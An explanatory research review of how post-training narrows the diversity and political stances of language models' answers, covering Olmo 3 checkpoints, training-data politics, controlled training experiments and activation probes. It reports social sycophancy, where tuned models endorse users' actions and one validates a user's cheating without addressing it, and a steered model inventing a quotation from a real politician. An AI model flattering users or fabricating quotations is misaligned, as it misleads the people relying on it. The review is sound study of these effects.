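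The recovery has two possible explanations. The base model's variety may have survived the first round of SFT in the weights, so the second round only had to make it accessible again, or the new demonstrations may have supplied different variety. The average distance between answers can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't show whether the model went back to the answers the base model used to give.

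Karouzos and colleagues say DPO had little effect on the Think line because little variety remained to lose. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect was also smaller in proportion to what remained. DPO removed 23 of the 62 points left in the Instruct line (37 percent), but only 4 of the 38 left in the Think line (11 percent). The preference data also differed, since the Instruct pairs included multi-turn conversations and answers written without reasoning.

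Most of the RL-Zero models received rewards for mathematics, code or instructions that a program could check. There is little reason for such training to change how they write about other subjects, so the RL-Zero figure doesn't show that training on rewards is harmless. In comparisons of stories, judges preferred RL-Zero's to the base model's only about half the time, while the finished Think and Instruct models won more than 97 percent of their comparisons. Rewards could greatly narrow a model's answers on the tasks they applied to directly. On grade-school math problems, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct line's diversity by an amount equal to 37 percent of the base model's. When rewards are based on people's opinions of an answer, the reward formula itself can also concentrate a model's answers, but the RL-Zero experiments didn't test this.

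The loss was in meaning more than in wording. On the story prompts, the Think line's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The researchers conclude that tuned models use varied language to express the same content. Part of the rise may be because base models often get stuck repeating a phrase at low temperatures, which would lower their score for distinct wording. Still, the results are a reason not to judge variety from vocabulary alone.

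### Fewer differences or fewer contradictions

PRISM, the task closest to contested questions, draws on conversations that people in many countries had with language models, some about values or controversial subjects. The Think line lost 78 percent of its semantic diversity on PRISM, compared with an average of 62 percent across all tasks. It lost almost the same share, 79 percent, on TruthfulQA, whose questions people often answer with popular misconceptions.

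On PRISM, contradictions unexpectedly still predominated among the finished Think model's answers, but not among the Instruct model's. Answers can be close in meaning by the distance measure and still disagree. For example, "Expanding car-free streets is worth the cost" and "expanding car-free streets is not worth the cost" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their embeddings will probably be close together.

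Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected several real positions or incoherence. Their math results make incoherence a serious possibility. When they stopped the Think model from reasoning, its score on grade-school problems rose from 0.70 to 0.87, indicating more contradiction, because it gave a variety of wrong answers. Answer length could also affect the score, since the classifier was trained on short pairs of sentences and PRISM answers may run to several paragraphs. If one answer focuses on the case for a policy and another on the case against it, the classifier might register a contradiction even though each answer mentions both sides.

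The drop in contradictions for Instruct could mean that the model settled on presenting both sides or on arguing for one. Suppose a base model gives 8 answers for car-free streets and 8 against. Of the 120 possible pairs, 64 contradict each other. None would if a tuned model gave 16 balanced answers, or if it argued for car-free streets all 16 times. Karouzos and colleagues describe the change as a narrowing of both form and stance. Their measures can't show which of the two happened.

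For the same reason, the study can't show when the balanced form appeared. Researchers could find out fairly easily with Ai2's checkpoints, by putting the ConflictingQA questions to each version of Olmo 3 and labeling the answers as Lake and colleagues did. A jump in "both" answers after SFT would suggest that the demonstrations taught the form, and a jump after DPO would suggest that the preference pairs did. They should also test the model before and after midtraining, because the instruction data in that stage may already have taught it the form.

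### Answering without the reasoning

The Think and Instruct models differ in both their training data and how they answer. If a long chain of reasoning leads a model to the same conclusion every time, skipping the reasoning should restore some variety. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting the Think models' replies with an empty reasoning section, so the models went straight to the answer.

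Diversity hardly changed at any stage. On requests with format rules, it rose by 0.025, compared with a gap of 0.153 between the base model and Think. On stories, it rose by 0.046, also a small part of the original loss. Quality suffered much more, with accuracy falling on all six tasks with checkable answers, by as much as 32 percent on geometry problems and one of the coding tasks. The researchers conclude that the narrowing is in the weights, because SFT had taught the model a narrow range of final answers as well as a way of reasoning toward them.

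This is good evidence that writing out the reasoning doesn't make the answers alike. The reasoning examples could still be the cause, since the model learned its range of answers from them. Also, Ai2 had trained the models to reason first, so answering without reasoning was unfamiliar to them.

Karouzos and colleagues go further and say that no change made only at inference time, when the model is already in use, can solve the problem. But Yun and colleagues recovered some variety by removing the chat template, and Zhang and colleagues did so by asking for several answers at once. Weights that usually produce a narrow range of answers can evidently still produce a wider one under a different prompt. The Olmo experiment rules out only one way of widening that range.

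### Wrong answers removed and right answers lost

On the six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured diversity among all 16 answers to a prompt and again among only the correct ones. This let them separate the diversity lost because tuning removed wrong answers from the diversity lost because correct answers became more alike. In an invented example, tuning lowers the diversity of all answers from 0.40 to 0.20 and that of correct answers from 0.30 to 0.18. The drop of 0.12 among correct answers is 60 percent of the overall drop of 0.20. The other 40 percent comes from removing the variety of wrong answers.

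Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 38 percent of the drop in variety on short programming problems and 83 percent on IFEval, a set of requests with format rules such as a word limit. The Think models kept more variety among correct answers than the Instruct models did.

Contested questions have no answer key, so neither percentage applies to them directly. IFEval is probably the better guide, because any answer that obeys the format rule counts as correct. Many different answers can pass, just as many positions on car-free streets can be reasonable. If the same pattern holds for contested questions, only a small part of the loss in variety would come from removing bad answers. But dull, confused or factually wrong answers can also pass the IFEval check, so some of the narrowing in the 83 percent figure may be an improvement that the check can't detect.

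On grade-school math problems, post-training made correct answers more reliable, but the base model could already find nearly all of them. The base model was right in 56 percent of single attempts and the Think model in 93 percent, yet every model in the study solved between 94 and 97 percent of the problems at least once in 16 tries. Lake and colleagues suspected the same pattern in open-ended questions, with the useful content already spread across the base model's samples. But each math problem has only one correct answer, so nothing is lost if a model gives that answer every time.

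### Political stances in the training data

If data composition determines where variety disappears, each dataset's political content should matter for contested questions. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the data for three model families, and could examine Olmo 3's data stage by stage. They drew large samples of English documents, excluding code and mathematics collections, and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The results for Olmo 3 follow.

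| Training stage | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 to 1 |
| Midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 to 1 |
| SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 to 1 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 to 1 |

Political documents are less common in the post-training data than in the pretraining data, but they lean further left. Most of the change comes from right-leaning text, whose share of the SFT data is about a sixth of its share of the pretraining data. This may be because much of the SFT data came from other chat-tuned models, which earlier studies have found to lean left. The classifier probably isn't exaggerating the imbalance by missing right-leaning text, since in tests on human-labeled news articles it found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles and 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. The DPO figures are harder to interpret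 because DPO moves a model toward one answer in each pair and away from the other.

The "neutral" category contains both documents with no political content and documents that discuss politics without an evident leaning, so a carefully balanced answer about immigration would be grouped with a recipe. The team found that most neutral documents were not political, but the table can't show whether balanced answers are more common in the SFT data than in the pretraining data. That comparison would be much better evidence of where the balanced form comes from than the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents.

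Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances in the data with those of the models. They took 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries, such as one on free childcare for at least three days a week, and asked each model whether it agreed. With rewordings, different instructions and repeated sampling at a temperature of 1, they collected 2,160 answers per statement. The scores run from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means a model switched between agreeing and disagreeing. The team scored the documents similarly, subtracting the number opposing a policy from the number supporting it and dividing by the total of the two. For example, 60 supporting documents and 40 opposing ones would give a score of 0.2.

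Across eight policy issues, stances in the data and in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The relationship already appeared in most of the base models and persisted through post-training. This suggests that a model's political leanings begin in pretraining, before it learns from people's demonstrations and ratings, and that a tuned model keeps much of them. The result fits the view that pretraining supplies the content of an answer and post-training its form.

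The correlation is a poor measure of whether post-training narrows those positions. If the documents score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues, a model with the same scores correlates perfectly with them, but so does a model that scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The first model's answers disagree with each other about as often as the documents do, while the second model's answers are nearly unanimous on the third issue. A developer could therefore remove most of the disagreement from a model's answers without lowering the correlation.

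The correlation also can't establish which dataset a stance came from. Ceron and colleagues found that different pretraining collections took very similar stances on the eight issues, so a model's stances might correlate well even with those in documents it had never trained on. To show that the data causes the stances, researchers would have to change the documents and retrain the model.

### Separating the position from the writing

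The Olmo 3 checkpoints all have seven billion parameters, and larger models may lose more variety, as Springer and colleagues found with stories. The team attributes the problem to SFT changing two things at once, and proposes a way to change only one.

In simplified notation, the probability of an answer y to a request x is

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every possible z. Here z is what the answer is going to be about, such as its topic or intent. R is how often the model chooses each z, and Q is how it writes the answer once it has chosen. Developers want SFT to improve Q, since base models often write badly or wander off the subject. But the demonstrations usually cover a narrow range of content, so SFT narrows R as well.

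Springer and colleagues' annotation-anchored training tries to keep R from pretraining and take Q from post-training. During pretraining, they put a short description before each document, with details such as its topic, the main action and the people in it. The model learns to predict these descriptions along with the text. Each SFT demonstration also has a description, but they exclude its tokens from the loss, so SFT doesn't directly train the model to change which descriptions it prefers. When someone makes a request, the model first generates a description and then writes an answer that fits it.

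On the story task, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85 percent of the gap in variety that ordinary SFT had opened. Variety also increased with model size instead of decreasing, and on three other sets of open-ended requests it was higher than with standard training. However, developers have to add the descriptions during pretraining and can't simply apply the method to a finished base model. Leaving the descriptions out of the penalty also doesn't guarantee that R stays the same, since the same weights produce both the description and the answer.

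The team measured variety in stories and other open-ended writing, not in positions on contested questions. If the method worked equally well on those, it might produce a model quite different from today's chat models. In the invented car-free streets example, the base model nearly always took one side. A model that kept those proportions and only learned to write better would give most users a polished case for one side. A developer who wanted balanced answers by default, as OpenAI's rules require, would have to change R on purpose.

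## Training a model toward one side or toward neutrality

The Olmo 3 checkpoints show at which training stages variety fell, but they can't show which feature of the data was responsible, because the data changed in many ways between stages. Researchers can establish cause by choosing the training signal themselves and varying only that, though only for signals much simpler than the mix of preferences used to train a commercial chat model.

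### How a small preference becomes a near-certain answer

Preference training can concentrate a model's answers even when annotators are almost evenly divided. The optimum of the RLHF objective, written out in full, is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. This β is the inverse of the β in the earlier formulas, so a larger value now means a weaker penalty for moving away from π_ref, the model before preference training.

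Suppose a model argues for car-free streets in half of its answers and against them in the other half, and the answers in favor get 0.2 more reward. By the formula for comparisons, this gap means that annotators prefer the answer in favor only 55 percent of the time. But if β is 20, training multiplies the odds of an answer in favor by exp(20 × 0.2), or about 55, which raises the share of such answers from 50 percent to about 98 percent, even without typicality bias.

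Researchers disagree about how well the penalty prevents this. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) presents it as the obvious remedy for a model collapsing onto a few answers. But *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the optimal model also concentrates on a few answers. On this view, a model that gives one answer 98 percent of the time has been optimized correctly for its objective.

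*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a different penalty for questions without a single correct answer. The penalty is meant to make the model's answers match the preferences in the reward model. In the car-free streets example, the ordinary formula would also do this if β were 1, because exp(0.2) is about 1.22, the ratio of 55 to 45. This works only because the starting model was evenly divided.

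If annotators prefer balanced answers, the formula favors them just as strongly as in the earlier calculation. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues tested answers that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the tradeoffs. Approval from the two sides differed by less than 5 percent on average, and people's approval of these answers was less than 10 percent below their approval of answers arguing their own side.

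This doesn't quite show that annotators would choose balance. Suppose people give their own side's answer an approval score of 0.75, a balanced answer 0.68 and the opposing side's answer 0.45 (invented figures). In an evenly divided group, each one-sided answer averages 0.60, so the balanced answer has the highest average although it is nobody's favorite. But annotators usually compare two answers, and if they always pick the one they like better, the balanced answer only ties with each one-sided answer. In a group split 60–40, it loses to the majority's answer by 60 to 40. The balanced answer wins only if some annotators prefer it to their own side's answer, follow guidelines that ask for balance, or choose more consistently when they strongly dislike an answer.

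### Training toward one side of a cultural value

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer trained models toward one side. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six cultural-value dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model toward each end, making twelve copies. They kept all questions about work and family out of the training data, along with a third of the questions on other topics.

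The researchers looked for two effects. Default collapse means that a model's answers to neutral prompts nearly always express the same perspective. Steerability loss means that telling the model to take another perspective becomes less effective. Either can happen without the other. For example, a model might always recommend a fixed itinerary when the prompt is neutral but still argue well for an open one when told to.

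The experiment doesn't compare base models with chat-tuned ones. The paper calls every starting checkpoint a "base model", but one of the three, GPT-4.1 mini, was already chat-tuned, and the paper doesn't say whether the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 models had received post-training. The training signal was artificial, since in most runs every example favored the same side.

The next table gives Llama 3.1's results on questions kept out of training. The last column shows results for a repair the team tried afterward.

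| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form default (4 = balanced, 7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form response to instructions (7 = fully followed) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

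The starting values of 50 percent and 4.00 are averages of runs trained toward opposite ends, so they don't show that the original model was neutral. On work and family, the models chose the side they were trained toward 99 percent of the time. They had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

The models' default also shifted in free-form answers, a format they had never trained on. But they seem to have lost much less steerability there than in multiple choice. When the models were told to argue for the side opposed by training, their average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, still on the requested side of the midpoint. At one earlier checkpoint, the models picked the trained multiple-choice option under almost any instruction, but their written answers still leaned toward the requested side.

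DPO on GPT-4.1 mini caused nearly complete default collapse at every β tested. Steerability depended much more on β: it was above 80 percent at a β of 0.5 but below 25 percent at a β of 20. With a low β, a developer could therefore give a model a strong default while preserving most of its ability to argue the other side.

Dierking and colleagues also ran RLHF with simulated annotators who disagreed. At the largest β, models chose the majority's side by default on 92 percent of questions when the annotators were unanimous, 93 percent when they were split 75–25, and 70 percent when they were split 55–45. Much of the minority's influence had already disappeared in the reward model, which scored the majority's option higher on nearly every question with a 75–25 split. With a 55–45 split, it did so on about two-thirds of the held-out questions, close to the tuned models' 70 percent. These figures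 are rougher than those for SFT because about a third of the free-form answers were malformed with unanimous annotators at the largest β.

### Failing to recognize the opposing answer

A model may fail to follow an instruction because it can't identify which answer fits, or it may identify that answer and still give the other one. To separate these cases, the team described one side's principle and asked the model which of the two options matched it. On most questions where steering failed, the model also couldn't identify the matching option. A smaller number fit the pattern of identifying the matching option but giving the other one.

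The researchers then fine-tuned the collapsed models only on recognition questions, covering both sides. As the table shows, this restored steerability while mostly preserving the trained default. But one of the twelve models then chose its trained side on only 35 percent of questions, and another gave valid free-form answers only 21 percent of the time.

The team has good reason not to claim that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability. The two tests have nearly identical wording and the same pair of options, so a model that had learned to pick one kind of option regardless of the prompt would fail both. This would also explain why the models could still argue for the opposing side in their own words.

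The link between recognition and steerability looks even weaker in a smaller experiment, which used political survey questions that most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans answered in opposite ways. After training toward one group, steerability, the share of questions on which the model followed both instructions, fell from 46 to 31 percent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66 percent, so it can restore steerability even when a loss of recognition doesn't explain the drop.

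Some of the damage may come from long training on a narrow multiple-choice task rather than from one-sidedness. In the RLHF runs with weak reward pressure, the default barely moved, yet the models became worse at following instructions in free-form answers. Their average score fell from 6.28 before training to 4.31 when β was 10 and 5.38 when β was 1,000. A run with the preferred options assigned at random would help to test this explanation.

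### Mixed opinions and real base models

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment that did start from base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B). They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed, and built eleven training sets in which the share of answers from one group ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

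The team couldn't measure the base models' opinions before training, because these models chose the first option listed on at least 94.9 percent of the questions. This adds to the doubt about Osman and colleagues' finding that a Llama base model never labeled itself neutral. It also means the experiment compares models trained on different mixtures, not one model before and after training.

On reworded versions of the training questions, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the data. In an invented example, a model trained on 70 percent Democratic answers might agree with Democrats 85 percent of the time. On average, this happened with all five combinations of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The result is surprising for SFT, because its penalty is lowest when the model matches the proportions in the data. The exaggeration persisted when the team scored the models' full probabilities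 instead of only their top answers. On questions the training data hadn't covered, opinions shifted in the same direction but by less. When the models reasoned before answering, their opinions stayed close to the proportions in the data.

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove a lean by training on an even mixture. A second round of SFT worked well, but DPO left the models close to where they started. The reward formula predicts this difference. If annotators are evenly divided, both sides earn the same reward, the exponential factor cancels out, and the model keeps its earlier proportions. So balanced preference pairs may not correct a lean acquired in SFT. That could matter for a model such as Olmo 3, whose SFT data contains about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

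A model can also pick up a political leaning from data with no opinions in it. The team had models with opposite leanings answer math, general-knowledge and commonsense questions, then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tested, the smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers' did. Developers often generate SFT data with other models, and checking that data for political content would not detect a leaning passed on this way.

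### Setting the proportions directly

Dierking and colleagues propose letting developers choose how often each position should appear. Their training objective keeps the usual reward but adds a penalty when the positions in a model's answers depart from a target. At the optimum, the share of each position is proportional to

p^(1 − α) · q^α

where p is its share after ordinary RLHF, q is its target share, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the target counts. In the car-free streets example, ordinary RLHF gave a 98–2 split. With a 50–50 target and an α of 0.5, the odds fall from 49 to their square root, 7, and the split becomes about 88–12. The formula changes only how often each position appears, so the mix of answers within each position stays the same.

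In two trial runs, the distribution of positions moved closer to its target but didn't reach it. The version the team ran pools answers across all questions on a dimension, so a model could meet the target while giving the same one-sided answer to a question every time. In one run, most of the improvement came from a drop in neutral answers, from 24 to 14 percent, because the target included none. Distributional and Overton pluralism conflict here, since training a model to match a divided population can make it less likely to write balanced answers.

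### A model trained to be neutral

Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, tested whether training can teach a model a neutral style. They were studying social sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to endorse whatever a user has done. They trained a neutral model from Qwen3-8B, which was already chat-tuned, to compare with their own remedy.

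For each training prompt, the model wrote ten answers, five of them after an instruction to be neutral and neither endorse nor criticize. GPT-5 mini labeled the answers, and the team used DPO to make the model prefer neutral answers to all others. After three rounds, the share of neutral answers to general advice questions rose from 3.9 to 45.4 percent. People answering the same questions were neutral only 9.5 percent of the time. For users' statements of harmful intentions, the model's share of neutral answers rose from 32.6 to 96.1 percent.

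The model had written both answers in every pair, so the training taught it to prefer one kind of answer it could already produce. This is good evidence that post-training can make a model neutral by default without teaching it anything new about the subject. Osman and colleagues could only suggest that developers' efforts explained the increase in neutral labels after tuning. This experiment shows that preference training can greatly increase neutrality, though it used a deliberately simple signal and a different measure of neutrality.

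After training toward neutrality, the model still implicitly endorsed the user's action in about 47 percent of its answers to the advice questions, down from about 85 percent before. These figures are what remains after subtracting the answers that the judge labeled as neutral, explicit endorsement or criticism.

Training for neutrality also had side effects. On the harmful statements, the neutral model accepted the user's framing and validated the user's feelings significantly more often than the model trained with the team's own method. One user wrote that they didn't really love their girlfriend and had cheated on her. The neutral model replied that the user's feelings were valid and that everyone goes through difficult times, but it didn't address the cheating. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that users may take such silence as approval.

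That reply avoids a verdict but doesn't present any sides. The training rewarded only the absence of a judgment. A closer test of balance would start from a base model, reward answers that set out several positions on contested questions, and count the positions that appear before and after training.

The team's own method did bring several viewpoints into training. For each prompt, a frozen copy of the model listed people whom the user's actions might affect and judged whether each would accept a given answer. Training then favored answers that everyone, including the user, would accept over those that anyone would reject. Considering more viewpoints during training made the model's answers to the harmful statements less neutral. The model took an explicit stance in 85.5 percent of them, up from 15.7 percent, and was neutral in only 10 percent.

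## What measurements inside the network show

Controlled training can change how often a model takes each side, but the model's answers don't show whether tuning erased what the network learned about partisan argument in pretraining or left that knowledge in place but unused. To find out, some researchers measure the numbers inside the network as it processes text. Most of this work on politics covers only chat-tuned models, but *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning.

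### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Each layer of a network represents each token as a list of numbers called activations (4,096 per token in Llama 3.1 8B). A linear probe predicts a label from a weighted sum of these activations. Researchers record the activations for many labeled texts, such as tweets by Democrats and Republicans, and fit one weight per activation so that the sum separates the labels. The weights define a direction, and the weighted sum is a text's score along it. If there were only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the score would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

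A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds each list of activations by combining a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers read the texts on which a feature is most active and label it, for example as "anti-Biden rhetoric".

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so researchers also use steering. They add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes and check whether the text changes.

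### One model before and after tuning

The probe came from a companion study, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026). Tam recorded the tuned model's activations on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and trained probes to predict the author's party. In pairs with one tweet from each party, the probe at layer 18 of 32 scored the Republican tweet higher about 93.5 percent of the time. The average score was −0.086 for Democratic tweets and 0.080 for Republican ones. When Tam asked the same model which party a tweet came from, it was right only 64.4 percent of the time. The gap suggests that the activations hold more information about party than the model uses in its answers, though the two percentages measure different things and many of the tweets aren't political.

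Tam gave both versions the same 84 unfinished sentences, on subjects from abortion and the Vietnam War to how to cook a steak. In the printed examples, the base model took sides, but not always the same side. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and wrote that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people". The tuned model called abortion access "a complex and sensitive topic" and began a list of arguments. It described Medicare for All as a proposal for universal coverage. Both versions gave practical advice about steak. Tam didn't count stances, but the examples fit the counts from Llama 2.

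Tam then scored each prompt with the probe and broke down the activations with a sparse autoencoder.

| Llama 3.1 8B on 84 prompts | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest score | −0.500 and 1.253 | −0.011 and 0.388 |
| Range of scores | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Average score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Different features active | 706 | 244 |

The autoencoder always uses 64 features per prompt, so the drop from 706 to 244 means that the prompts shared more features after tuning. Tam also singled out five features with recognizable political content, such as attacks on President Biden and advocacy of progressive laws. A few prompts activated some of these features in the base model, but none activated any of them in the tuned model.

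Tam concludes that tuning left the partisan structure in the network but disconnected it from the output. If so, anything that reconnects the two, such as the model's guess about a user's party, could make the tuned model write partisan text again. Meta tuned Llama 3.1 in several rounds of SFT and DPO, so the comparison can't show which kind of training was responsible.

### A probe trained on the tuned model

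The narrowing of the scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe was trained on the tuned model and the base model may represent party along a different direction. Tam acknowledges in a footnote that the base scores shouldn't be read as partisan and that a proper reading would need a probe trained on the base model. The completions seem to follow the scores, with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, at the top and the American Civil Liberties Union at the bottom, but this is an impression from a few examples.

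A partisan direction found in a base model may or may not carry over to its tuned version. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the direction for truthfulness was very similar in base and tuned models and worked for steering both, while the direction for refusing a request differed and transferred poorly.

The range also depends heavily on the Heritage Foundation prompt, whose score is nearly five standard deviations above the base model's average. But whatever the scores measure, their spread is narrower in the tuned model even without that prompt. Removing it would lower the base model's standard deviation only from 0.235 to about 0.20, which is still almost three times the tuned model's.

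Measurements inside the network clearly reflect more than politics. The tuned model's average of 0.169 is about twice the average for tweets by actual Republicans, although Tam describes its answers as neutral. Tam traced about two-thirds of this average to a constant that the autoencoder adds to every prompt, which reflects the typical congressional tweet. Most of the features' contribution came from one that was active on formal, structured writing. The tweets that activated it most covered many subjects but had numbered items and cited sources, and 18 of 20 came from Republicans. An answer can therefore score as more Republican just because it resembles a numbered briefing.

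The format of the prompts might also explain some of the narrowing. Tam doesn't say whether the tuned model received its chat template, but several of its answers restate the prompt, as a reply would. If it did receive the template, and Tam read the activations at the last token, as in the companion study, that token would be the same piece of the template in all 84 prompts. In the base model, it would be the last word of the prompt, such as "be" or "would". This difference alone would probably make the tuned model's activations more alike, which would narrow the scores and reduce the number of different features. Running both models with and without the template would show how much this matters.

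The five political features are a small sample chosen by hand. Tam ranked the features by how much they helped predict party, read the 30 tweets that most activated each of the top ones, and kept five that made sense as political content. The labels are imprecise. Tam calls feature 19268 "progressive legislative advocacy" in this study, but says in the companion study that it is about voting rights and democracy. Feature 12677, labeled as social justice advocacy, was active in the base model on six prompts, including ones about a healthy breakfast, saving for retirement and buying a car.

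The tuned model still uses these features when it reads partisan tweets. Their feature numbers match those in the companion study, where Tam trained the autoencoder on the tuned model's activations. The features were inactive on 84 short prompts, but Tam doesn't report whether they became active later, as the model wrote out the arguments for and against.

### Pushing both models toward one side

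Steering could provide stronger evidence because it tests how changing the activations affects the text. Tam steered both models on 12 prompts, using two of the political features, three features for writing style, and the probe's full direction. Tam applied each at five strengths from −6 to 6, where 0 means no steering. This produced 360 texts per model, one for each combination of prompt, feature or direction, and strength.

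The clearest example is a prompt about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in the federal government. Without steering, the base model wrote that the programs were "not only a good idea, they are the law". With the anti-Biden feature at full strength, it called them "a joke". In both cases, the tuned model described what the programs were designed to do. Tam reports the same pattern across the political prompts and concludes that tuning "severs the causal pathway" from these features to the text.

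Tam also points out that steering changed the partisan score by exactly the same amount in both models, and takes this to mean that the tuned model's internal representation still responds. But the shifts had to be identical. If h is the list of activations, w the probe's weights, d the steering direction and α its strength, the new score is

w · (h + αd) = w · h + α(w · d)

The last term doesn't contain h, so the change is the same whatever the model's activations were. In the example with two activations, adding 3 to the first raises the score by 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, whether it started at 2 or at 200. Tam mentions this arithmetic when presenting the scores, but it means we can learn how the two models respond only from the texts, not from the scores.

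The printed texts give less support than the summary suggests. Only one of the three political examples from the steered base model changed sides, the one that called DEI programs a joke. The other two used the progressive feature on prompts where the base model already took a progressive position. The steered text on abortion opened with the same words as the unsteered text, "a right, not a privilege", and then added specific claims about a ban on federal funding.

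One text per setting is also too few for a base model, which may take a different side on another try. A fair test would draw many samples at each strength and compare the share on each side. It would also include random directions to show how much any push of that size disturbs the text. Tam reports neither. Tam also used the same absolute strengths in both models. If the tuned model's activations are larger overall, the same push changes them proportionally less.

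The tuned text also changed slightly. Under the anti-Biden feature, the model wrote that DEI programs aim for a workplace that respects the differences of all employees. Under the progressive feature, it wrote that they address "historical and systemic barriers" facing marginalized groups. Tam calls this a subtle shift in framing. Both texts are neutral in form, but the second presents as fact a claim that opponents of the programs would dispute.

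### Whether tuning severed the connection

Tam's own companion study is hard to reconcile with the word "severs". It steered the tuned model along the probe's full direction on 150 political prompts, with pushes equal to 15 to 30 percent of the size of the activations. The model wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective" when pushed left, and called it "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. It attributed the second phrase to a real Republican congressman, apparently inventing the quotation. If a push along one direction can reverse the tuned model's position, the connection must still exist.

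The effects were uneven. Pushing the model left and pushing it right both produced arguments against repealing Obamacare, and a push to the right on enlarging the Supreme Court produced a text defending the idea's constitutionality. Removing the direction didn't reliably produce neutral text either, as the model then wrote that Medicare for All would be "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that later layers may restore what the intervention removed.

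Tam cites these earlier results in *The Neutral Mask* as evidence that the neutrality is fragile, but ends with a milder claim, that the model learned during tuning not to use the partisan directions under normal conditions. The milder claim fits both studies better. Their results may differ for at least three reasons. First, the single features may be too narrow, since the full direction moved the partisan score about eight times as far as the anti-Biden feature did at the same strength. Second, Tam also steered along the full direction in the paired experiment but printed none of those texts. Third, the steering in the companion study may have been stronger.

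The two studies may also have used different prompt formats. In the companion study, the tuned model's texts read like a base model's output. They continue from mid-sentence, and some include bylines or quotations like those in a news article. In the paired study, the same model answered in the style of an assistant. If only the paired study used the chat template, the template may have caused part of the resistance to steering, as it caused part of the uniformity in Yun and colleagues' tests.

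Researchers could test the stronger claim, that tuning cut the connection, by gradually increasing the push in both models, with the same prompt format and many samples at each strength. If tuning cut the connection, the tuned model's text would become incoherent before it took a side. If tuning only weakened it, the tuned model would take a side, but at a higher strength than the base model.

Some separate evidence suggests that a political lean can be present inside a network but absent from its answer. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied eight open models with their chat templates. They asked Mistral 7B whether taxing the rich more to help the poor would have a positive or negative effect, then converted each layer's activations into the words the model would most likely have written from there. When they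 steered the model toward the political right, the likely answer became "negative" in the later layers, but the last two layers changed it to the beginning of "subjective". An answer that starts this way can go on to say that the model can't take a position.

This looks rather like the mask in Tam's title. But it is only one example, and Hu and colleagues didn't run the same test on base models, so they can't show that tuning created the override. In other examples, steering did change the side that Mistral took in its written answer.

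### Political directions in other chat-tuned models

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, had already found political directions in three other models, all of them chat-tuned: Llama 2 Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and Vicuna 7B. They prompted the models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all members of a single Congress, and trained linear probes to predict how liberal or conservative each politician's voting record was. For politicians left out of training, the best Llama 2 Chat probe produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking by voting record. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached about 0.15, and more flexible, nonlinear probes did hardly any better than the linear ones.

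The prompts contained little besides a name, so the probes could have been detecting a memorized fact about each person. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied them to essays as the models wrote them. In a balanced essay on immigration by Mistral, the reading was liberal during the case for immigration and conservative during the case against it, so the probe was evidently detecting something more general than names. Tam's scores give only one reading per prompt, so a score near the middle could mean that the model is taking no side or that it is about to present two sides in turn.

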